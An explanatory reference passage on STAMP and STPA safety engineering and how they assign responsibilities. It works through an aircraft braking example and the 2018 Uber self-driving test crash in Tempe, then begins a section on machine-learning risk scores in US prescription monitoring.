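# STAMP and STPA: assigning safety responsibilities in AI systems by modelling who controls what

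## How STAMP and STPA assign safety responsibilities

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a model of how accidents happen. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it from about 2000 onward with software-heavy systems such as aircraft and spacecraft in mind. In STAMP, accidents come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour, and a broken part is only one way control can be inadequate. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a hazard analysis method based on STAMP. Engineers use it to work out in advance how a system could cause harm and what each part must do to prevent that. A companion method, CAST, applies the same model to accidents that have already happened.

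Analysts have since applied these methods to a self-driving test car, machine learning in public services, image generators, language-model agents and an AI developer's own operations. The methods appeal partly because an STPA analysis assigns responsibilities. The analyst draws the system as a hierarchy of controllers and writes down what each one must do to keep the whole system safe. A controller is anything that issues commands, such as a pilot, a manager, a regulator or a computer. "Responsibility" is an engineering term here and does not by itself mean blame or legal liability. It is an open question whether a responsibility on a diagram amounts to a duty that some person, team or organisation can own.

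### Accidents in which no part fails

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) says her work began when an engineer at Hughes Aircraft called her during her first week on a computer science faculty to ask about what he called "software safety" on a torpedo project. She told him she knew nothing about it. About twenty years later, she was discouraged because engineers did their safety analyses conscientiously, but the work seemed to make little difference to accidents. She decided that the problem was the assumptions behind the analyses.

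The main assumption was that an accident is a chain of failures. Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook is the standard practical guide to STPA, illustrate it with a tank explosion. Moisture gets into the tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the operating pressure bursts it, and fragments injure people nearby. An engineer using this model looks for a link to break, perhaps by overdesigning the tank or putting up a barrier, and estimates the risk by combining the probabilities of the links. This calculation is valid only if each failure is a random event with a known rate, which is close enough to true for a tank. But a program with a mistaken requirement will do the wrong thing every time the situation arises, so it has no such failure rate.

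The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows what the chain leaves out. The spacecraft's software had to shut off the descent engines at landing, which it detected through sensors in the landing legs. The legs normally gave off false signals as they unfolded, but nobody had written this into the software's requirements. The software engineers had also chosen to start the landing-detection code early, to even out the load on the processor, so it was already running when the legs unfolded. The software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

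In engineering, a part fails when it does not perform the function its requirements define. The legs and the software both met their requirements, so neither failed. Leveson calls this kind of event a component interaction accident, to distinguish it from an accident in which something breaks.

A second case, from Leveson and Thomas, also involves human operators. In 2012 a Tupolev aircraft landed in Moscow in a crosswind, touching down so softly that the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not trip. Thrust reversers are dangerous in the air, so the design kept them locked until those switches signalled a landing. The pilots assumed the reversers would deploy as usual and called for high engine power to stop sooner. Instead, the engines drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment. The accident happened even though the lock worked as designed and the pilots did what would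 have worked after a normal landing.

The same pattern can occur across a whole organisation. Drawing on the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, Leveson retells the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge, which killed 193 passengers and crew. The assistant boatswain normally closed the bow doors, and the first officer normally stayed on deck until he had seen them shut. That day the assistant boatswain was asleep in his cabin, and the first officer had gone back to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule, which was common practice. The captain could not see the doors and had no indicator light for them, so he assumed they were closed. Other people had already decided on the ship's undivided car deck, the design of the harbour ramp and the sailing schedule, each working from the information they had.

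Leveson concludes from cases like these that reliability and safety are different properties. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while releasing toxins into the neighbourhood. An operator who departs from a faulty procedure is by definition unreliable, but may prevent deaths by doing so. STAMP keeps component failures as one kind of cause among several, so it can still express everything the chain model could.

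The early evidence on whether STPA finds more hazards in practice than older methods comes from its own developers. In a paper that applied STPA to the organisational side of a public water system, Leveson (2003) reported that the method gave a more complete analysis than a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident through the failures behind it. Leveson and Thomas go further, writing that in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods found, and more, at lower cost. Their handbook deliberately omits academic references and sends the reader to workshop presentations for some of the comparisons, so it cannot settle the question by itself.

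### The control loop

If accidents can arise from interactions between parts that all work, then something has to control how the parts behave together. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with air traffic. Without air traffic control, each airline would fly whenever and wherever suited it, and too many would try to land at Chicago or Heathrow at five in the afternoon. Air traffic control keeps the aircraft apart and the traffic moving, which no airline could do for the whole airspace. STAMP treats safety in general this way. Somebody states a safety constraint, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and controllers enforce it.

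The basic unit is a feedback loop. A controller sends control actions (commands, instructions, settings) to the process below it and receives feedback about the state of that process. It chooses each action by applying a rule to its process model, which is its current picture of the thing it controls. A pilot's process model is mental, and the rule comes from training and procedures. A computer's process model is a set of stored values, and the rule is its program. When the process model is wrong, a sensible rule can yield a dangerous command. The Polar Lander's software, for example, applied a rule that was right for a spacecraft that had landed, but the spacecraft had not landed yet.

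Missing feedback is a common reason why controllers misjudge the state of what they control. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although its cockpit used the same production parts as the real aircraft, where the pedals held up. The simulator's software was the cause. A real aircraft pitches slightly nose-down as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not reproduce this, so pilots who were waiting to feel it braked longer and harder than necessary. Possible responses included blaming or retraining the pilots and buying stronger pedals. Leveson and Thomas conclude that the software should be fixed, which makes the remedy the job of the people who program the simulator rather than the pilots.

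"Control" in this literature includes maintenance schedules, government regulation, insurance and company culture as well as commands to a valve. Some controls work without a controller having to act. Leveson gives the example of a high-power outlet behind a door, wired so that opening the door breaks the circuit. If a sensor and a computer cut the power instead, the computer has to detect the open door, interpret the reading and respond before a hand reaches the outlet. Designers often have good reasons to use active controls like this, such as flexibility or weight, but each one adds a responsibility that some controller must carry out every time.

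Real systems contain many control loops, which STPA arranges into a hierarchy called a control structure. Controllers with more authority sit higher in the diagram, so control actions run down and feedback runs up. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction 2024*, contrasts this with the more familiar practice of breaking an aircraft down into functions such as "provide thrust" and "reduce drag", which does not help analysts find functions that are missing or unsafe as designed. The control structure shows who directs whom, and can expose a controller that lacks the information it needs to choose its commands, or two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same equipment.

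Deciding who controls whom takes some judgement. Leveson and Thomas use "control" to mean making decisions in pursuit of a goal, usually with some supervision of whatever is below, so causing a reaction is not enough. A pilot who declares an emergency will get a response from air traffic control, but they count the declaration as feedback because pilots have no authority over the airspace.

### From a hazard to a responsibility

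*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the method into four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. Leveson and Thomas illustrate all four steps with a teaching example about aircraft wheel brakes.

The analyst first identifies losses, which are outcomes that the stakeholders regard as unacceptable. For the aircraft, these include injury or death, damage to the aircraft, and dissatisfied customers. The analyst then identifies hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. This definition focuses the analysis on what designers can influence, so bad weather is not a hazard. "Brake failure" is not a hazard either, because it is only one possible cause, and listing it would lead the analyst to overlook the others. The hazard in the example, H-4, is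 that an aircraft on the ground comes too close to other objects.

To prevent H-4, somebody or something has to control how the aircraft slows down, speeds up and steers. Asking how each could go wrong produces ten narrower hazards. One, H-4.1, is that the aircraft does not slow down enough on landing, in a rejected takeoff or while taxiing. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, and reversing H-4.1 gives SC-6.1 (constraints and hazards are numbered differently). SC-6.1 says that the aircraft must decelerate within a certain time of landing or a rejected takeoff, and at a certain minimum rate, with the number of seconds and the rate both marked "TBD" (to be determined). SC-6.1 omits taxiing, which H-4.1 included, so another constraint would have to cover it.

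Under constraint SC-6.2, uneven braking must not swing the aircraft off its path. SC-6.3 forbids deceleration after V1, the point in a takeoff beyond which stopping is more dangerous than continuing.

Up to this point no one has been given anything to do. That changes in the modelling step. The analyst starts with the aircraft as a whole, picks out subsystems that could slow it, such as wheel brakes and reverse thrust, and then looks inside the wheel brakes. There the example places a computer, the Brake System Control Unit or BSCU, between the flight crew and the brakes themselves. One of the BSCU's functions is an autobrake, which the crew can set before landing. With the controllers on the page, the engineers divide up the work needed to satisfy the constraints:

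| Controller | Responsibility | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel brakes | R-1: slow the wheels on command from the BSCU or the crew | SC-6.1 |
| BSCU | R-2: apply the brakes when the crew asks | SC-6.1 |
| BSCU | R-3: pulse the brakes in a skid | SC-6.2 |
| BSCU | R-4: brake automatically on landing or in a rejected takeoff | SC-6.1 |
| Flight crew | R-5: decide when the aircraft needs to brake | SC-6.1, SC-6.3 |
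| Flight crew | R-6: choose autobrake, normal or manual braking | SC-6.1 |
| Flight crew | R-7: set up the BSCU and autobrake beforehand | SC-6.1 |
| Flight crew | R-8: monitor braking; in a malfunction, disable the BSCU and brake by hand | SC-6.1, SC-6.2 |

Seven of the eight responsibilities trace back to SC-6.1. That constraint, on deceleration, is divided among the brakes, a computer and the crew, and it holds only if their efforts combine. The team chooses how to divide the work, and another team could drop the autobrake and give R-4 to the pilots without weakening the analysis. The method links each responsibility to the constraint it serves, so a reviewer can look for a constraint that no controller serves, or for two controllers whose responsibilities conflict.

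The responsibilities then determine what else the design must contain. The crew needs a control for disabling a malfunctioning BSCU (R-8) and a manual path to the brakes for braking by hand.

The analyst derives feedback by the same reasoning, with one extra step, first asking what a controller must know to carry out its responsibility and then which signal could provide that information. For R-3, the BSCU's process model must register that the aircraft is skidding so that the BSCU can pulse the brakes, and wheel speeds together with data from the aircraft's inertial sensors can show this. For R-4, the BSCU must register that the aircraft has landed or that the pilots have rejected the takeoff, so it needs readings of the weight on the wheels and the angle of the throttle lever. For R-8, the crew must know that the BSCU is malfunctioning, so the cockpit must display the BSCU's faults. The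 same analysis of the captain's responsibilities on the *Herald* would have revealed the missing indicator light.

A control structure shows how control is intended to work, which may differ from what happens. Leveson and Thomas write that it "does not assume obedience". An arrow from air traffic control to a flight crew means only that a channel for instructions exists or will be built. Air traffic control may send nothing, or the wrong instruction, and the radio may be out. The pilots may also disregard the instruction, and sometimes they should, because they can refuse one when the safety of the flight requires it. Feedback can likewise arrive late, wrong or not at all. In the last two steps of STPA, analysts look for ways the intended control could fail.

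### Unsafe control actions and their causes

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types and call the list provably complete. First, the controller can omit an action that the situation needs, as when the autobrake doesn't command braking during a landing. Second, it can give an action that the situation makes dangerous, such as braking during a normal takeoff. Third, it can give a suitable action too early, too late or out of order, such as braking too many seconds after touchdown. Fourth, it can stop a continuous action too soon or continue it too long, such as releasing the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. Braking too weakly counts as the second type, because the controller gives the action but in the wrong amount.

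Each entry names the controller, the type, the action, the circumstances and the hazard it leads to. The circumstances matter because no engineer would build in a command that was always dangerous. In the example, UCA-1 is that the autobrake does not give the brake command during the landing roll when the BSCU is armed, which leads to H-4.1. UCA-1 stays on the list despite existing safeguards, such as pilots who could perhaps brake by hand in time, because STPA is a worst-case method. Nobody would design an autobrake to omit the command on the grounds that a pilot might step in.

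Inverting the unsafe action, UCA-1, gives a constraint on the controller, C-1, which requires the autobrake to give the brake command during the landing roll when the BSCU is armed.

For landings, this constraint is nearly the same as R-4, but it adds the condition "when armed". That condition makes the computer's responsibility depend on the crew's, because arming the BSCU is part of R-7. A companion constraint, C-3, comes from the case of late braking and adds a deadline in seconds after touchdown, though the number is again TBD.

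The step can also reveal duties missing from the original list. None of the BSCU's three responsibilities traces to SC-6.3, the constraint against slowing down after V1; only the crew's R-5 does. But the BSCU can apply the brakes automatically, and considering when that would be dangerous leads to C-2, which forbids the autobrake from braking during a normal takeoff.

The last step is to identify loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could happen. For example, an armed autobrake may fail to brake as the aircraft rolls down the runway because its computer has broken. A more instructive scenario is that the computer's process model still has the aircraft in flight. This can happen when the wheels skim over water on a wet runway without spinning up, when a crosswind landing gives conflicting air and ground readings, or when filtering delays the wheel-speed signal. The Tupolev's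 reversers stayed locked in Moscow for much the same reason.

In another scenario, the process model wrongly shows that the aircraft has stopped. When the BSCU pulses the brakes to stop a skid (R-3), the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero. The autobrake (R-4) then withholds the brake command while the aircraft is still moving. Carrying out R-3 has therefore prevented the BSCU from carrying out R-4, and checking each function separately could miss this.

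Harm can also occur when every command is correct. The BSCU may send the brake command when the braking system has lost hydraulic pressure, or when an earlier command has switched the system to alternate braking, which bypasses the BSCU.

STPA analyses the crew's responsibilities in the same way. One unsafe action is leaving the BSCU switched on while the braking system behaves abnormally. In Leveson and Thomas's scenario for this action, the fault indication works and the pilots see it, but they do nothing because their operating procedures didn't include switching the BSCU off when it appears. Switching off a healthy BSCU is also on the list, because the crew loses anti-skid protection when it may need it. R-8 therefore requires the crew to make a correct diagnosis quickly, and whether it can do so depends partly on procedures written outside the cockpit.

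### From a responsibility to a duty that someone owns

Half of the responsibilities in the braking example, R-1 to R-4, belong to a set of brakes and a computer, which cannot explain or correct a missed duty. This does not matter for finding hazards, and Leveson and Thomas deliberately treat people and machines alike so that the analysis covers how they affect one another. But assigning R-4 to the BSCU only identifies the component that performs the function. A further step has to identify the person or organisation accountable for making sure that the autobrake works.

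Leveson and Thomas want companies to define responsibility, authority and accountability for every function at every level. They reject the idea that safety is everybody's job: "If everyone is responsible for safety, then nobody is." One of their sample diagrams shows a product development company in which four controllers at the same level are assumed to coordinate with one another, and Leveson and Thomas point out that no individual has that task. They also provide a long checklist of general safety responsibilities, from setting company policy to reducing spurious alarms, but they leave users to decide who should take which, since that depends on how each company runs itself.

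To judge whether they have done so, a yardstick is needed that STPA does not itself contain. The following five tests are this reference's own. A responsibility counts as an ownable duty if it has:

- an owner: a named person, team or organisation that can answer for it;
- an action: something specific that the owner must do;
- a condition or deadline: the circumstances that call for the action, or the time by which the owner must take it;
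- the means: the authority, information and resources to take it;
- a check: a way for somebody to see whether the owner did it.

The five tests require about as much care over responsibilities as the handbook requires over leading indicators, its term for warning signs that an assumption behind a design no longer holds. For these, Leveson and Thomas want a record of how and when somebody will check the assumption and what to do if it turns out to be false, with responsibility assigned for following through.

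The *Herald* shows why naming the person responsible for a task is not enough. One crew member was customarily responsible for closing the bow doors before the ship left its berth. But the check that they were closed depended on a first officer who, by common practice, no longer always stayed to make it, and the captain had no other way of knowing whether they were.

R-4, the automatic braking, clearly states its action, applying the brakes, and its condition, a landing or a rejected takeoff. The deadline stays blank until somebody replaces TBD with a number. The means exist on paper, as weight and throttle readings and a path to the brakes, but the wet-runway and crosswind scenarios show that those readings can mislead the computer exactly when stopping distance is short. Engineers can check R-4 by turning C-1 and C-3 into test cases once they have a number to test against. R-4 fails outright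 on the owner.

Repairing it requires a separate sentence that gives people a duty. For example, the sentence could require the manufacturer's braking team to show, before the aircraft enters service, that the autobrake engages within a set number of seconds of touchdown, on wet runways and in crosswinds, and require an engineer from outside the team to review the test results. This example is illustrative and does not come from the handbook. R-4 remains the function, and the new sentence attaches to it a duty that a team, unlike the BSCU, could accept, dispute or neglect.

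R-8 starts from a better position because flight crews consist of people. But Leveson and Thomas group two or three pilots under the label "flight crew" to keep the diagram readable, and R-8 does not specify which of them watches the brakes and which switches off the BSCU. An airline would have to decide that. The actions (monitor, disable, brake by hand) and the condition (a malfunction) are clear. R-8 has no deadline, although the detailed tables of unsafe actions include a crew switching off the BSCU too late for the alternate brakes to help, again without giving a number of seconds. Recorded flight data or an audit could show afterwards what the crew did. The handbook recommends both for testing assumptions during operation but does not connect them to R-8.

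R-8's main weakness is that the crew may lack the means to carry it out. They can disable the BSCU only if the cockpit shows that something is wrong with it. In the handbook's scenario, even that is not enough, because the procedures don't specify what to do next. Holding the pilots to R-8 would then make them responsible for a decision that other people had left out of the manual. The crew can be responsible for R-8 only after those who design the fault indication and those who write the operating procedures have taken on duties of their own, and the braking example names neither group.

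## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018

In the braking example, engineers divided up responsibilities before anything had gone wrong. CAST is applied after a loss, so the controllers it identifies can be compared with the people whom investigators and courts pursued. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Her death has since been the subject of a CAST analysis, an investigation and court proceedings.

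### The questions CAST asks

CAST reuses the losses, hazards, safety constraints and control structure of STPA, but the analyst draws the structure as it stood on the day of the accident. For each controller, the analyst asks:

- what it was responsible for;
- what it did, or left undone, that contributed to the loss;
- what its process model was, and where that model was wrong;
- what in its circumstances made those actions seem reasonable at the time.

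The analyst then looks across the whole structure for weaknesses that can't be traced to a single controller, such as poor coordination or a gradual loosening of controls, and finishes with recommendations. *Models and methods for collision analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2019), which includes a CAST analysis of the Tempe crash, sorts the possible flaws into three groups. A controller may not enforce a constraint, its commands may not take effect properly, or its feedback may be missing, late or wrong.

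The question about circumstances sets CAST apart from an ordinary search for errors. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) explain that CAST analysts should generally presume that the people running a system were trying to avoid failure and made the best judgements they could with what they knew. If an analyst's only explanation is that the operator was careless, the analysis is unfinished, because the next operator will work under the same conditions. This assumption is harder to apply to the Tempe crash, because the operator's phone was streaming a television show.

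### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash largely from the car's own data. Software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had been driving the car for about 19 minutes, with one operator in the driver's seat. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, when its radar first detected the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg.

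| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
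| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been, so it kept treating Herzberg as something that had just appeared. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a history, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It never predicted that she would walk across, because it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. As with the Mars Polar Lander, the process model was wrong even though the equipment was working. The system reported no sensor faults, and the NTSB found no mechanical defect in the car.

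At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her, but at 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and ATG's emergency rules applied. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or required the deceleration to build up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency it suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it verified the hazard and calculated another path. ATG had added this delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason.

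After the delay, the software would apply the maximum braking it was allowed only if that could still avoid the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to lessen the impact.

These rules made hard braking unlikely in the situations that most called for it. An emergency was defined as a situation that the permitted braking could not resolve, and another second of approach would usually make it worse unless the obstacle moved away. Removing the delay alone would not have been enough in Tempe, because the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking at the permitted rate of build-up and had only 1.2 seconds.

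The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and she took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever ATG's software was driving. Volvo and ATG regarded Volvo's system and ATG's as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

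That left the operator as the main safeguard. She had placed her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and she looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. The last glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet used for logging events, but its data showed no interaction near the time of the crash. The street lights were on and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

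### How the company and the state supervised the test

When the operator joined ATG in June 2017, each test car carried two people. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other logged unusual events on a laptop. That September and October, ATG gave both tasks to the driver, reasoning that a new tablet had made logging simpler. The company described the change as an operational decision that let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, the self-driving affiliate of General Motors, used two people in each car.

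ATG's procedures told the remaining operator to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. Using a phone while operating a car could lead to dismissal. A camera in each car filmed the operators, so ATG could check whether they complied. Managers rarely checked the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, retraining nine and dismissing nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the Tempe crash.

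These facts begin to answer CAST's question about circumstances. The operator had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode. Nobody had reprimanded her, and ATG had given her an award for her performance in late 2017. The NTSB attributes her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to stop closely watching automation that has been reliable. Complacency explains how the habit could form, but doesn't make it safe or permissible.

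The managers' process model may have been wrong in a similar way. ATG's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. In 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode since September 2016, another vehicle hit the test car. A manager could easily have concluded from this record that other drivers were the main danger. The NTSB does not report how ATG's managers interpreted the record, so this is only one possible explanation for their confidence.

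Parts of the company also failed to share information. ATG taught its operators to scan for jaywalkers and trained them with motorised dummies, and several operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Yet the software did not account for jaywalkers. A dedicated safety manager might have noticed the mismatch, but ATG did not have one, and its head of operations carried out those duties. ATG also had no safety division or formal safety plan.

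The state and federal governments supervised the testing even less than the company did. According to Stanton and colleagues, Arizona's governor encouraged Uber to test there after California revoked the registrations of Uber's cars in a dispute over permits. A 2015 executive order required only that someone, inside or outside the vehicle, be able to direct its movement if necessary. On 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before the crash, a new order required companies testing empty cars to submit a written statement of compliance. ATG did not have to submit one because its cars carried an operator. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require them.

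### Eight methods applied to one crash

Stanton and colleagues were looking for a method that a proposed British road accident investigation branch could use. They analysed the Tempe crash with eight methods, including CAST. They did this before the NTSB had finished its investigation, using the agency's short preliminary report and news coverage.

The CAST analysis finds flaws at every level. Volvo had allowed Uber's engineers to disable its safety system, and there were no international standards for safe vehicle automation. Federal and state governments had no regulations on risk assessment and safe testing, and the engineering body SAE had no standard for tests on public roads. Local government had built a paved strip in the central reservation that looked like a crossing, with a small, unlit sign saying it was not one.

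Within Uber, training did not prevent drivers from using phones or engineers from switching off the Volvo system. At the level of the car and the road, Herzberg did not obey the sign, the driver received no warning, and the emergency braking did not activate. The driver's phone use appears in this account only as a failure of Uber's training.

The NTSB's later findings make it hard to accept Stanton and colleagues' conclusion that the failures mainly concerned control rather than feedback. Camera footage gave ATG direct feedback about its operators, but managers seldom looked at it. The operator also lacked feedback, because the car did not alert her when it had detected an emergency and was withholding the brakes. Adding these findings to the analysis would shift some responsibility from the people who trained the operators to those who supervised them and those who designed the alerts.

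The NTSB's final investigation also changes the account of who was responsible for the lack of emergency braking. Stanton and colleagues write that the software called for emergency braking, which Uber's engineers had disabled to avoid an erratic ride. The NTSB distinguishes the decision to switch off Volvo's system, because of the radar and brake conflicts, from the decision to restrict braking by ATG's own software, because of false alarms. An analyst who treats these as one decision will overlook whoever approved ATG's emergency rules.

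Another limitation is that the written CAST analysis lists flaws at each level but does not work through any controller's process model or explain why Uber's managers considered one operator sufficient. Without these, the analysis does not explain why the flaws arose.

The other methods cover different parts of what happened. A fault tree reduces the crash to three events that had to coincide: Herzberg crossed where she did, the emergency braking did not activate, and the driver intervened too late. STEP, which plots actions along a timeline, shows the order of events but leaves out managers and regulators. HFACS, a classification of human error developed for aviation, includes Uber overloading the driver and failing to identify risky behaviour, but its standard form does not include government.

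Only CAST and AcciMap covered every level from equipment to government. AcciMap, devised by Jens Rasmussen, links decisions and events across the levels of a system. The AcciMap analysis of the Tempe crash included 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events, and led to 21 recommendations. Stanton and colleagues preferred AcciMap overall, partly because they found it easier to use. They based the practical ratings on their own expertise. They also took one set of criteria from Rasmussen's theory of accidents, and they acknowledge that this favours his method.

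AcciMap's recommendations go further in assigning duties than the CAST findings, because each one assigns an action to a level of the system. For instance, Uber should undertake "comprehensive analysis of human and technical risks", and governments should require permits for road tests. But the recommendations do not specify who at Uber should do the analysis or which agency should issue the permits, and none includes a deadline.

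### Three duties put to the tests

Together, the CAST findings and the NTSB's evidence imply duties for the operator, Uber's managers and the state. The table applies the five tests of an ownable duty to one duty at each level, as things stood on the day of the crash.

| Test | Operator: watch the road and take over in an emergency | Uber's managers: assess the risk before removing a safeguard | Arizona: review test plans before allowing tests |
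|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The operator on shift | Head of operations, by default | Nobody assigned |
| Action | Set out in procedures | No written procedure | None required |
| Condition or deadline | An emergency, but no alert when it began | None set | None set |
| Means | A clear view and full controls, but a second task and no partner | Staff, video and access to Volvo | Power to suspend testing, but no review process |
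| Check | Video, rarely reviewed | None | None |

The operator's duty comes closest to passing. It clearly belonged to her and specified an action, and in the last six seconds she could see Herzberg and stop the car. The condition for intervening is less satisfactory. ATG expected operators to intervene when a collision was truly imminent, but its software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact and did not alert her. She had to decide earlier, on her own, that the car was failing to respond.

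Staying that attentive for a whole shift was also harder than doing so for six seconds. ATG's changes after the crash suggest that the company came to see this as a problem for management as well as for operators. It put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who had to review the video and decide whether to act. This gave supervisors their own duty, with a clear trigger and the information they needed to carry it out.

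The managers' duty fell to the head of operations only because he or she did a safety manager's work. The head of operations also belonged to the part of the business that ran the tests, and the single-operator policy helped it meet its aim of running more cars. No document required a risk assessment before such a change. ATG was able to solve the conflicts that had justified switching off Volvo's emergency braking, and doing so took about nine months. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority, so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

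ATG also moved the operational safety and training teams from the operations department to a new safety department. This gave responsibility for assessing risk to people who were independent of those running the tests.

Arizona had almost no duty to oversee the tests. The state's transport department could have reviewed Uber's plans, but neither executive order required it to. The state did have the power to stop the tests, and used it eight days after the crash, when the governor ordered the department to suspend them. The NTSB later recommended that Arizona require an application that includes a plan for managing crash risk and operator inattention, and have a group of experts evaluate the application before issuing a permit. This would give the duty an action and a condition, but the recommendation is addressed to the state as a whole, so Arizona would still have to decide which officials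 should be responsible for it. The NTSB found that by November 2019 the state had taken no steps to create such a process.

At the federal level, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the safety self-assessments mandatory and evaluate them. On 11 December 2019, the NTSB (2019) asked for a response within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) replied after 86 days, on 6 March. The deadline applied only to the reply and set no date for any new requirement.

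### Where the law placed responsibility

Prosecutors charged only the operator. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who handled the case in place of the local prosecutor, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In August 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

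This outcome follows the order in the table. The operator's duty was the most clearly defined, and Arizona law already contained versions of it. Drivers had to take due care to avoid pedestrians and were not allowed to watch television at the wheel. No comparable rule required ATG's managers to assess the risk before they removed the second operator, and Arizona had not required its officials to review a test plan. Other factors may matter as much, including the difficulty of proving a crime against a company, and a single case cannot separate them. But a control structure can show that managers shaped the conditions in which an operator failed, even when there is no offence to charge them with.

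The investigation and the prosecution were also separate. The county attorney's decision on Uber came eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report, which contains the fullest account of what the company had neglected. Federal law bars the use of such reports in civil claims for damages. This separation helps the agency investigate without deciding anyone's liability, but it also means that a controller named in an NTSB report does not have to answer to a court as a result.

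The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed ATG's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and inadequate measures against complacency as contributing factors, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. Herzberg's crossing of the road and the state transport department's insufficient oversight were further contributing factors. CAST does not single out one probable cause, and an analyst using it would have treated the operator's distraction as something that the levels above her were supposed to control.

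The NTSB's one recommendation to ATG was to finish putting in place a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. ATG had already begun that work and expected it to take four to five years.

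## Machine learning in public services: prescription monitoring and Dutch agencies

The Tempe investigators had a single crash to start from, but a public agency that uses machine learning to decide whom to treat, pay or investigate can do harm across thousands of decisions, none of which looks like an accident. Roel Dobbe, who trained as a control engineer and studies public algorithms at Delft University of Technology, argues in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that Leveson's lessons also apply to AI systems.

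Dobbe begins from Leveson's point that reliability and safety are different properties. He writes that research labelled AI safety has mostly concentrated on the model's input data, parameters and objective function (the quantity the model is trained to maximise or minimise). This leaves out how people use the model's output and how it interacts with other systems. Making a model more accurate may leave a hazard in place, so Dobbe wants to focus on eliminating hazards from the whole system.

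In 2022, applying STPA to AI was still mostly a proposal. STPA had been used on spacecraft and nuclear plants, but nobody had established whether it could find harms such as discrimination. A group based mainly at the Naval Postgraduate School tried it on software that helps decide whether patients get their medicine.

### A risk score for patients

*System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2022) applied STPA to the risk scores in US prescription drug monitoring programmes, which are meant to curb addiction, drug misuse and overdose deaths. Its five authors included Joshua Kroll, who also worked on the later paper about disasters, and Shalaleh Rismani, who has since studied how practitioners use STPA. About three months later, *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) expanded the case and added one on facial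 recognition.

All 50 US states mandate a prescription monitoring programme. When a doctor prescribes certain classes of controlled drugs, or a pharmacist dispenses them, a machine-learning model estimates the risk that the patient will misuse them. An informal search confirmed that 27 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) relied heavily on such a risk score. Five of the seven largest pharmacy businesses also required their pharmacists to use one. Many of these states and companies bought the same product from one outside vendor.

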